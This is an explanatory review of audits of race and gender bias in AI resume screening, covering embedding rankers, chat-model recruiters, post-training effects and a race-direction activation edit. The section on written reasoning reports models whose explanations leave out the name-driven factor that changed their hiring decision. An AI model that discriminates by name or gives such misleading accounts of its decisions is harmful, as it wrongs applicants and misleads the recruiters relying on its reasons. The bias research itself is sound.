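Deletion still helped a great deal. The same researchers trained screeners on suitability scores with a built-in gender bias. With the original biographies, only 19 to 25 of each screener's top 100 applicants were women. With the cleaned ones, the gender with fewer places had 40 to 48. The researchers also trained the screener to hide gender from a second network trained to predict it. This helped with the original biographies, but generally less than deleting the words.

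Real resumes probably contain more proxies than synthetic ones. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) cites research finding that women more often use words like "cared" and "volunteered", and men words like "repaired" and "competed". An employer can't delete all such words without losing useful information. For example, cutting "captain of the women's rugby team" removes evidence of leadership along with a clue to gender.

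### Ranking by embedding

An embedding model can rank resumes without any record of past hires. The program compares each resume's embedding with that of the job description and ranks the resumes from highest to lowest cosine similarity. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes this method as the core of modern systems for matching candidates to jobs. Any preference for certain names comes from the embedding model, which learned from general text.

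In this invented example, each embedding has only three numbers, while real ones have hundreds or thousands. The job description is (0.80, 0.60, 0.00). A resume with the name Greg is (0.70, 0.70, 0.10), and the same resume with the name Jamal is (0.70, 0.70, 0.20). Their cosines with the job description are 0.985 and 0.970. The employer interviews the top three candidates:

| Place | If the name is Greg | If the name is Jamal |
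|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candidate A (0.991) | Candidate A (0.991) |
| 2 | Greg (0.985) | Candidate B (0.978) |
| 3 | Candidate B (0.978) | Candidate C (0.974) |
| 4, no interview | Candidate C (0.974) | Jamal (0.970) |

Jamal loses the interview because of a difference of 0.015. Differences this small matter because real scores are close together. In Wilson and Caliskan's data, resumes from the right occupation scored on average only 0.044 higher than resumes from the wrong one.

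### Wilson and Caliskan's test

Wilson and Caliskan applied this method to 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions from public collections, covering nine occupations: chief executives, marketing and sales managers, other managers, human resources workers, accountants, engineers, secondary school teachers, designers and sales workers. The three embedding models, E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, are all derived from the language model Mistral-7B.

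They used 120 first names, always with the surname Williams, which Black and White Americans are about equally likely to have. The main tests used 80 of the names, 20 each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each resume therefore had 80 versions that were identical except for the first name. For each job description, the researchers selected the 10 percent of versions with the highest cosines. They then used a chi-square test to check whether the groups had equal shares of the selected versions:

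chi-square = sum over groups of (number selected − number expected)² / number expected

If a list has 160 places and neither of two groups is preferred, each is expected to get 80. A list with 95 White names and 65 Black names gives 225/80 + 225/80 = 5.6. This is above 3.84, the same threshold as in McNemar's test, so the test counts as showing a preference for White names. A split of 90 to 70 gives 2.5, which is below the threshold and counts as no significant difference.

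Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests for each comparison. The results were:

| Groups compared | Tests favouring the first | Tests favouring the second | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
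| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first row is slightly odd, because 8.6 percent of 27 tests would be 2.3 tests. Perhaps it combines results from several cutoffs, though this is a guess. 85.1 percent is about 23 of the 27 tests.

Black men's names did worst by far. Men's names were favoured overall, but Black women's names usually beat Black men's, and White men's names had no advantage over White women's. Among the models, only E5 favoured Black names over White ones in any test, and only GritLM favoured women's names over men's in any test.

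The models' preferences did not match the demographics of each occupation. For example, they favored women's names in one of the tests for engineers, although women make up only 15 percent of American workers in that category. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models treat White and male names as a general default instead of applying stereotypes about particular jobs.

### What "85 percent" means

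The main result is that the models selected White-associated names significantly more often than Black-associated names in 85% of tests, whether the advantage was large or small. People often misread this as meaning that a White candidate beat an equally qualified Black one in 85 of 100 contests, or that 85% of the selected candidates were White. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) can give the first impression because it reports that the models favoured White-associated names "85% of the time", as can Kitahara and Yamaguchi's *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which refers to "85% of comparisons".

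In Wilson and Caliskan's resume-screening tests, the models did select Black men's names, but never significantly more often than White men's. The researchers' own summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), could be misread as saying the models never selected them, because it states that Black men's names "were selected 0% of the time" compared with White men's names.

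With enough data, even a tiny advantage is statistically significant. The data for accountants included 133 resumes, each in 80 versions, and 99 job descriptions, so selecting the top tenth for every job gives about 105,000 selections per model. If each test pooled all the jobs in an occupation, as the total of 27 tests suggests, a split of 50.4 to 49.6 percent would have been significant.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the data to measure the size of the advantage. For GritLM, it compared White and Black men in shortlists of 50 and divided the lower selection rate by the higher one. The average ratio was 0.763, so the less successful group got about 76 places for every 100 that went to the other. The ratio was below 0.8, a common American rule of thumb for discrimination, in 55 percent of cases and below 0.666 in 21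 percent.

These figures need to be compared with chance, because the lower rate is always divided by the higher one, so any random difference between the groups pushes the ratio below 1. If coin tosses decided which group got each of 50 places, the ratio would be below 0.8 about 48 percent of the time. The real shortlists are less random than that, since versions of the same resume tend to rank close together. Still, some of the 55 percent probably comes from quirks of particular names. But chance is a poor explanation for the direction of the bias, because White men came out ahead of Black men in all 27 tests.

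### What the result depends on

Shortening a resume can make the name matter more often and change which group benefits. Wilson and Caliskan repeated the tests with resumes cut down to a name and a job title. The share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63 to 85 percent, entirely because more tests favoured women. The share favouring White names fell to 62.9 percent, and the share favouring Black names rose to 33.3 percent.

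The choice of names matters even more. For the main tests, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they used White names about as common as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9 percent of tests and White names in 22.2 percent.

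This seriously weakens the claim that the models prefer White people because of their race. They may respond partly to how familiar a name is. That would still hurt Black applicants if their names are rarer in the text the models learned from, so the first set of names may be a better guide to what happens in practice. But neither set isolates race. The most common White women's name in the first set is May, much of whose frequency comes from the month and the verb. The second set includes Ethel, Mildred and Elmer, which may suggest an older applicant.

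The 27 tests are also less independent than they look, because they reuse the same names and the three models are closely related. The models were among the best open ones in April 2024, but their results do not show how newer models or other companies' models behave.

### Later tests

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, ran the closest replication, testing two embedding models from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. They used 100 first names for each of the same four groups. All four models sometimes selected the groups unequally, but they did not all favour the same group. White women most often had the largest share of the top tenth with Cohere's model (48 percent of the time), and White men did with Mistral's (73 percent). On average, 3.7 percent of tests were significant when the researchers analysed job posts individually, compared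 with 30.7 percent when they combined the posts for each occupation.

Seshadri and colleagues then changed the names on resumes that had ranked in the top five. On average, nearly half of these resumes fell out of the top five when given a name associated with another race or gender. A different name from the same group had about the same effect. Typing errors and spacing changes also altered the rankings. With Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73 percent of the top-five resumes out of the top five.

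Much of the movement is therefore general instability, which can easily look like prejudice after a single name swap. But some of it does depend on the group. With Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's pushed out 63 percent of the top five, while the reverse change pushed out only 28 percent. Instability alone should not produce such a large difference.

*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) reports similar instability in ColBERTv2, an older program that compares texts word by word. Swapping names changed the score by about 11 percent on average, and swapping invented strings of letters changed it by about 14 percent. A changed score alone does not show that the program reacted to race, but an applicant with an unusual name could lose out whether or not it did.

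No one seems to have published a repeat of the racial name test on embedding models released in 2025 or 2026. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, tested 11 models, including the recent Qwen3 Embedding, but they changed only gendered wording. In English, switching between masculine and feminine wording moved a profile by less than half a place on average. In French, Spanish and German, where job titles and adjectives often change with gender, the average move was between 80 and 525 places, depending on the model and language. Most of these moves were far down the list, but with some models the top ten also changed. The English result suggests that pronouns have little effect on ranking, but it is weak evidence about names, because the English versions differed by only a few pronouns.

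## Chat models as recruiters: what changing the name does

Unlike an embedding model, which only measures how similar two texts are, a chat model follows instructions. An employer can tell it to act as a hiring manager, paste in a job posting and a resume, and ask it to assess the candidate. Neither kind of model needs records of past hires. With a chat model, the wording of the prompt can make any preference for certain names stronger or weaker.

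Researchers can ask the model for a yes or no, a score, or a ranking of several candidates. A ranking forces the model to choose even between candidates who are practically identical. Chat models pick their words partly at random, so the same resume can get different answers on different runs. Researchers can switch this randomness off so that the model always gives its most likely answer. A small effect of a name then changes the answer only when "yes" and "no" were almost equally likely.

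In all the main tests below, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. None of these tests examined a product that an employer was using.

### Bloomberg's ranking test

In 2024 Bloomberg tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on real postings from Fortune 500 companies for a financial analyst, a software engineer, an HR specialist and a retail manager. Lerner describes the design in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*. For each job, the reporters had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical resumes. They gave each resume a name from a different group (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White, and male or female), shuffled the order and asked the model to rank all eight. They drew on 800 names and ran about 1,000 rankings per job. Without bias, each group would come first about 125 times per job.

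Black-sounding names were the least likely to be ranked first for the analyst job. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, Asian women's names ranked first for that job more than twice as often as Black men's. But the bias varied by job, and GPT favored women's names for the HR job.

Lerner, whose company runs practice interviews for engineers, checked Bloomberg's published counts with a chi-square test. For the analyst and HR jobs, GPT-3.5's rankings differed among the eight groups by far more than chance would explain. GPT-3.5's results for the other two jobs, and GPT-4's for all four, could easily be due to chance. Bloomberg reported that Black women's names came first for the software job only 11 percent of the time, or in about 110 of 1,000 rankings. With eight groups, an unbiased ranker would leave at least one group that low about half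 the time.

Lerner was right to ask for a significance test, but her conclusion that "ChatGPT isn't racist" goes too far. Her own table shows a clear difference between groups for GPT-3.5 on two jobs. The test combines race and gender, so the HR result may be mostly about gender, but that is a less convincing explanation for the analyst job. As she acknowledges in a footnote, 1,000 rankings also can't rule out a modest bias in GPT-4.

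The same footnote argues that ChatGPT was less biased than human recruiters, because Black candidates lost 1.5 percentage points in Bloomberg's data and 2.1 points in the large field experiment by Kline and colleagues. These numbers are not comparable because their baselines differ. Losing 1.5 points from an even share of 12.5 percent is a 12 percent reduction, while losing 2.1 points from a contact rate of 25.1 percent is a reduction of about 8 percent.

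Lerner also asked GPT-4 to grade several thousand engineers from their LinkedIn profiles and compared the grades with their results in technical interviews. The grades could separate the engineers into a group with a 50 percent chance of passing and one with a 45 percent chance, barely better than guessing. GPT-4 overrated graduates of top universities. A screener like this could turn away many good applicants even if it ignored their names.

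### Teaching applicants in Texas

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request. They used the 801 that included both a resume and a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, title and pronouns. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random, and removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as mentions of a husband or wife.

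The prompt listed what the district wanted in a teacher and asked for a paragraph on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, followed by several ratings from 1 to 5, the last on whether to hire the person. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reports the same pattern and suggests post-training as the cause. In its *Supplemental Material*, which covers 11 models, hiring rates differed by a few percentage points, and the differences were largest when only top ratings counted as hires.

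Gaebler and colleagues then tried to eliminate the effect in GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt four times, dropped the written summary, left out the interviews and told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination. They also moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, in case the diversity of the Texas district had influenced the model's responses. The effect persisted each time. This is good evidence that it didn't depend on one particular prompt, though all the checks used one model and one occupation.

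For any one applicant, random variation probably affected the rating more than the name did. In preliminary trials, ratings of the same application varied by around half a point from run to run. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the original applications, the gaps between the groups' hiring rates barely changed. Most of those gaps must therefore have come from the rest of the application, whether through real differences in qualifications, proxies for race and gender, or both.

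### 361,000 invented applicants

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, used a much larger sample and got a less clear-cut result. They generated about 361,000 resumes for 20 entry-level jobs by drawing work experience, education and skills at random from real-world patterns. They gave each resume a name that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and had GPT-3.5 score it from 0 to 100. The sample was large enough that the four groups were equally qualified on average, even though the resumes were not matched pairs.

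White men are the comparison group in these results, and the last column counts everyone with a score of at least 80 as hired:

| Group | Difference in average score | Difference in chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

About 35 percent of all the resumes scored 80 or higher. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so even an average loss of 0.3 points out of 100 can mean that about 6 in 100 Black men lost five points while the rest lost nothing, and that some of those six fell below the threshold of 80.

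An analysis of race alone would have missed most of this. Black applicants scored only 0.07 lower than White ones on average, because the higher scores of Black women nearly cancelled out the lower scores of Black men. With equal numbers in each group, the figures in the table give a callback gap of 1.4 points favouring White men over Black men, 0.3 points favouring Black women over White women, and about 0.6 points favouring White names overall.

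The state on the resume also seemed to matter. GPT-3.5 favoured women more strongly, and penalised Black men less, when the applicant came from California or New York than when they came from Texas, Florida or Georgia. An and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the states' politics, but this is largely speculation because the comparison covers only five states.

The version published in 2025 added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All five models scored women higher. An and colleagues report differences of about 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired, and bias against Black men in "many" of the models. Their summary for a general audience, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), first reports lower scores for Black men in most of the models but later describes the pattern as consistent across all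 five. The more cautious wording is probably correct.

### Fourteen models and one prompt

Gao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using 6,006 entry-level postings from large American companies. For each posting they created four pairs of applicants, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, job history, age and gender, but one had a Black-sounding first and last name and the other a White-sounding one. The names came from the lists of Bertrand and Mullainathan and of Kline and colleagues. Each model saw one applicant at a time, with randomness switched off, and had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

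GPT-3.5 gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so

callback gap = 100 × (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 100 × 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 points

McNemar's test gives 509² / 1,396, or about 186, far above the usual threshold of 3.84, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Because the four pairs for each posting are not independent, Gao and colleagues also calculated a confidence interval that treats each posting as a unit, which runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

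To test for gender bias, they compared men and women of the same race in 48,048 pairs per model. In this table, a positive race gap favours White names and a positive gender gap favours men:

| Model | Release | Share advanced in the race test | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
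| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
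| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, which seems a year too early, but it is a later model either way.

None of the 13 later models favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, and in four (Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.3, GPT-oss-120b and GPT-5.4-mini) the race gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps for Gemini and Grok were borderline, and were not statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, and the other two showed no clear gap.

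*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when resumes were identical except for the name, models rated women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them. But the models recommended lower salaries for women, in some cases around 89 cents for each dollar offered to a man.

In Gao and colleagues' tables, GPT-oss-120b advanced 13 percent of applicants in the race test but 45 percent in the gender test, although both tests used the same postings and the same kind of profiles. The rates for GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemini also differed between the two tests, by 5 to 9 points. Gao and colleagues do not explain this. A difference between the two runs would not necessarily bias the race and gender gaps, since it would affect both members of a pair, but the results for GPT-oss-120b deserve less trust than the others.

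### Whether the bias reversed between generations

Gao and colleagues interpret these results as a reversal between generations of models. In their account, the early model reproduced the prejudice of human employers, later post-training overshot in the other direction, and OpenAI's newest model is close to neutral. The evidence for the later models is fairly strong, at least for this prompt. The evidence for the earlier generation is weak, because it consists of one model, and other tests of GPT-3.5 gave different results:

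| Test of GPT-3.5 | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Black names came first least often for the analyst job | Preferred women for the HR job |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rated Black applicants higher | Rated women higher |
| An and colleagues | Scored Black men below White men, but Black women above White women | Scored women higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Advanced White names more often | Advanced men more often |

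Gao and colleagues' result on gender differs from the others. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which might explain some of the disagreement. Gaebler and colleagues used the one from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues give only a release date of May 2023. But version differences cannot explain all of it. According to *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, one audit of the June 2023 version found extensive racial and gender bias in resume screening, while another audit of the same version found neither.

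The eight models in the first study by Gaebler and colleagues generally leaned towards minority applicants, and they also included Anthropic's Claude 2, from 2023. It therefore seems quite possible that some models from 2023 already favoured Black applicants, and that GPT-3.5 favoured White ones only in certain tasks. Establishing a change between generations would require giving the same prompt to several models from 2023.

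The later models don't move steadily towards neutrality either. GLM-5.1, the newest of the 14, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The idea that post-training has matured depends mainly on GPT-5.4-mini, but Llama 3.3 had almost the same race gap in 2024.

Size may matter as much as age. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B came out a few months apart, and the second is about nine times as large. Their race gaps differ by 2.85 points, slightly more than the 2.73 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Many of the 14 models are small or fast ones, with names like "mini", "Flash" and "Haiku", and Gao and colleagues did not test the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The results are still relevant because an employer with thousands of resumes might well choose a cheap model, but they are a poor guide to how the strongest models would behave.

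Gao and colleagues also argue that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, as one would expect if the same post-training caused both. The correlation across the 13 models with both results is about 0.3, but without GPT-3.5 it is about −0.07, which is effectively zero. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gap in favour of women but no clear race gap, while Llama 3.1 has the largest gap in favour of Black names but only a modest one in favour of women.

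The results could differ from those of a real screening tool because the models had to answer in one word and Gao and colleagues turned off reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning greatly reduced stereotyped word associations in Claude Opus 4.1, so it might change hiring decisions too. However, GPT-3.5 rated the Texas teachers much the same whether or not it wrote a summary first.

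The postings also gave the models only the company, job title, location and date. Without duties or requirements, the models had little basis for judging whether an applicant suited the job, so a name could have more influence. An and colleagues' results held up when they added a full job advertisement to the prompt, which is some evidence against this worry. But that test used only GPT-3.5, and neither change has been tried on the newer models in this design. Other audits from 2026 disagree about name effects. Young and Matthews report, for example, that Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found no significant difference in any of 36 planned comparisons.

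### What one to three points means for 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 equally qualified people apply, half with White-sounding names and half with Black-sounding ones. Each point of the callback gap then amounts to 50 people:

| Who screens | Gap | Difference in the number advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Large employers in the field experiment | +2.1 | 105 more White-named applicants |
| GPT-3.5 | +2.12 | 106 more White-named applicants |
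| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 7 more Black-named applicants |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | 52 more Black-named applicants |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | about 150 more Black-named applicants |

GPT-3.5's gap is about the same as the human gap. It looks larger to Gao and colleagues only because they use the lower human figure of 1.6 points. Of the later models, only Llama 3.1 had a gap larger than the human one, and its gap was in the opposite direction.

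Equal gaps can still have different effects. GPT-3.5 advanced 91 percent of applicants, so it would reject about 400 of the 5,000 White-named applicants and 500 of the 5,000 Black-named ones. A Black-sounding name would therefore raise the risk of rejection by about a quarter. The employers in the field experiment contacted far fewer people, so the same gap raised the risk of hearing nothing by only about 3 percent. But an employer who used GPT-3.5 would still have about 9,100 applicants to sort through, and most rejections would happen at that later stage.

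The gap between the two groups also leaves out cases where names helped some applicants and hurt others, to the extent that these effects cancel out. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4 percent. At that rate, about 740 of the 10,000 applicants would get a different answer with the other name, even though the two groups would end up only seven people apart. For Llama 3.1, about 1,500 applicants would get a different answer.

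It is unclear how many of these changed answers have anything to do with race. Seshadri and colleagues found that embedding models reshuffled their rankings about as much when the new name came from the same group as when it came from a different one. Gao and colleagues did not check for this by including pairs of two White-sounding names or two Black-sounding names. GPT-5.4-mini may be reacting mostly to the letters in a name, in which case it might treat Emily and Anne as differently as Emily and Lakisha. Rejecting an applicant for that reason would still be unfair, but it probably wouldn't be racial discrimination.

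## Why some newer models favour Black and female candidates

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status on the resume to avoid the ambiguity of names. Post-trained models chose Black candidates 8 percent more often than otherwise identical White ones and women 13 percent more often than men, but disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. "Alignment" in the title means post-training.

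### Race, gender and disability stated outright

Wang and colleagues created 100 candidates for each of 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment. They drew each candidate's education, experience and skills from official data about the occupation, and made eight versions of each resume, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. Each of 29 models then made 70,800 choices between two candidates who usually differed in both qualifications and group.

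To separate these influences, they estimated how much weight each model gave to each feature:

log(odds of choosing candidate 1) = sum over features of weight × (candidate 1's value − candidate 2's value)

Averaged over the 20 post-trained models, being Black had a weight of 0.079. This multiplies the odds by e^0.079, or 1.08, which is where the 8 percent comes from. In a contest between two equally qualified candidates, it means that the Black candidate wins about 52 times in 100. The weights also show how much education or experience would have the same effect:

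| Stated characteristic | Wins in 100 equal contests | Equivalent in education | Equivalent in work experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman (against a man) | 53 | 12 months more | 12 weeks more |
| Black (against White) | 52 | 8 months more | 8 weeks more |
| Disabled (against not disabled) | 48 | 6.5 months less | 7 weeks less |

Wang and colleagues compare the effects only with education, which makes them look larger than a comparison with work experience would, because a year of work experience counted about four times as much as a year of education. Still, every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The results for disability varied from model to model.

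### What post-training changed

Wang and colleagues compared ten of the post-trained models with their pretrained versions. Both versions of each model had the same design and pretraining and judged the same pairs of resumes, so any difference between their choices must come from post-training. The comparison cannot show which part of post-training is responsible, since that stage includes example answers, human ratings and safety training.

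In the pretrained versions, being Black had a weight of 0.019, which gives the Black candidate 50.5 wins in 100 equal contests. Post-training added 0.077 to the weight, an increase of 413 percent, and raised the wins to 52.4. The percentage is large because the starting weight was close to zero. It is also imprecise, since the margin of error on the starting weight alone would allow anything from about 280 to 770 percent.

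Nor did post-training single out race and gender. The pretrained models chose almost at random, and post-training made them respond more strongly to nearly everything on the resume:

| Feature | Weight before | Weight after | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
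| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |

Before post-training, being Black helped a candidate about as much as 10 extra months of education, and afterwards about as much as 12. Wang and colleagues describe the disability penalty as 152 percent worse after post-training, but measured in education it fell from about 19 months to 11. Post-training did increase all three effects on applicants' chances of being chosen, which is what matters to applicants. But much of the increase seems to come from models learning to do the task at all, rather than from a new preference for particular groups.

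*Monocultural Biases* (2026) also found a small shift in the same direction. Post-trained models were roughly 1.1 to 1.5 percent more likely than their pretrained versions to call back Black and female applicants. They also treated older applicants worse.

### Proposed mechanisms

Wang and colleagues examined whether the advantage came from how the models weighed qualifications. Post-trained models gave members of all three disadvantaged groups more credit for the same skills. A one-standard-deviation improvement in skills was worth 0.19 to a White man without a disability and 0.31 to a Black man without one. Women and Black candidates also gained slightly more from each year of experience, but disabled candidates gained slightly less. Some human employers show a similar pattern, perhaps because they assume that someone who earned the same credentials despite more obstacles must be more able.

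Missing information had the opposite effect. Resumes without work experience also lacked descriptions of skills, which were listed under each past job. Post-training introduced an extra penalty for these resumes if the candidate was a woman, Black or disabled. This penalty roughly halved the advantage of Black candidates. Human employers can behave this way too, when a resume lacks information and they rely on low expectations of the candidate's group instead.

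At average qualifications, the first mechanism adds 0.061 to a Black candidate's weight and the second subtracts only 0.011. For disabled candidates, the first adds 0.037, the smallest gain of the three groups, and the second subtracts 0.015, the largest reduction. This describes where the advantage appears but does not explain why post-training would teach a model to value a Black applicant's skills more.

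Wang and colleagues looked for a deeper cause in the safety examples used to post-train Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully open training data. Of 110,295 examples, 5.8 percent mentioned gender, 5.1 percent race and 4.6 percent disability. The gap was wider among conversations that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 40 percent less often than race. This could explain why disabled candidates did not benefit as the other groups did, but it is a correlation across three groups in one model family. A proper test would be to add examples about disability, repeat the post-training and check whether the penalty disappears.

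### Company details and anti-bias instructions

Stating race isn't necessary to produce a gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used 111 real resumes from information technology workers and changed only the name and pronouns. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a reminder of the law to a long statement on fair hiring. In a plain prompt, the models treated Black and White names almost equally. Then Karvonen and Marks added the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers website. Averaged over the four instructions, their raw data give these results, with negative gaps favouring Black names:

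| Model | Advanced, plain prompt | Gap | Advanced, Meta details | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | −1.1 | 68% | −8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | −0.5 | 49% | −8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −1.1 | 59% | −6.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | −1.9 | 40% | −11.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86% | +0.7 | 54% | −10.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | −0.5 | 83% | −3.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | −0.5 | 80% | −2.1 |

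Women also had an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one. Similar gaps appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir.

Meta's page praised varied backgrounds, but the gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity, so this praise probably wasn't what led the models to favour minorities. A simpler explanation is that the added details made the models more selective. A model that advances 95 percent of applicants makes few close decisions that a name could change, and the two models that still advanced the most applicants had the smallest gaps. Selectivity can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4o advanced 75 percent in the plain test with a gap of about one point, while Gemma 3 27B advanced 83 percent with the Meta details and had a gap of nearly four points.

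One of the four instructions explicitly banned discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them. With that instruction and the Meta details, Claude and GPT-4o still favoured Black names by 7 points and Gemini by 11. The instructions did not remove the gap, but the published data include no runs without an instruction, so it is unclear whether the instructions reduced it.

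Other studies found fairness instructions unreliable. In *RupeeBias* (2026), which tested economic advice for people in India, a fairness instruction reduced bias in many models, did little in others and increased it in GLM 5.1. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women in a Japanese hiring test and that fairness instructions were not enough to stop this preference. An employer who adds a fairness instruction to the prompt should therefore test it on the model and job in question.

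### What the written reasoning leaves out

Karvonen and Marks asked three models for one or two sentences of reasoning before each answer. They report that the gap with Meta's details disappeared, although in their raw data GPT-4o still favoured Black names by about 4 points. When they also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, all three showed clear gaps. With one of the instructions, GPT-4o advanced 12.6 percent of candidates with Black-sounding names to an interview, twice the 6.3 percent for those with White-sounding names.

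None of the explanations mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude Sonnet 4's built-in reasoning on 63 resumes where changing the name changed the decision, and again found no mention of either. In one case, the model accepted Tamika Williams for her long experience, engineering degree and leadership. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same resume, because his experience was mostly in government and the military and he had not worked at a modern technology company. A recruiter who saw only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

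*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,336 applications based on the same study's resumes. The researchers counted a bias as unmentioned if the model's reasoning cited the characteristic in at most 30 percent of the decisions that the characteristic changed. All seven models had at least one unmentioned gap in favour of women or Black candidates, mostly of 3 to 5 points. But the researchers excluded many other tests because the reasoning cited race or gender too often, even if only to dismiss it. Reasoning sometimes shows that a model has detected a candidate's race, but the lack of any mention is poor evidence that race made no difference to the decision.

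### Editing the race direction

As an alternative to instructions, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal numbers while it read the resume. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents each piece of text as a list of numbers called an activation. The edit works as follows:

1. Run the model on short invented texts with White-associated and Black-associated cues, and record the activations at each layer.
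2. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the race direction. Divide each number in it by how much that number normally varies, then scale the result to length 1 and call it u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u. The point halfway between the two is b.
4. When the model reads a real resume, move every activation v along u until it reaches b:

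new v = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the race direction, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and the group averages are at 5 for White names and 3 for Black names, so b is 4. A resume with a White name has the activation (2.2, 4.6), at position 5, and the same resume with a Black name has (1.0, 3.0), at position 3. The edit moves both to (1.6, 3.8). The later steps of the calculation then get identical input, so they cannot treat the two resumes differently.

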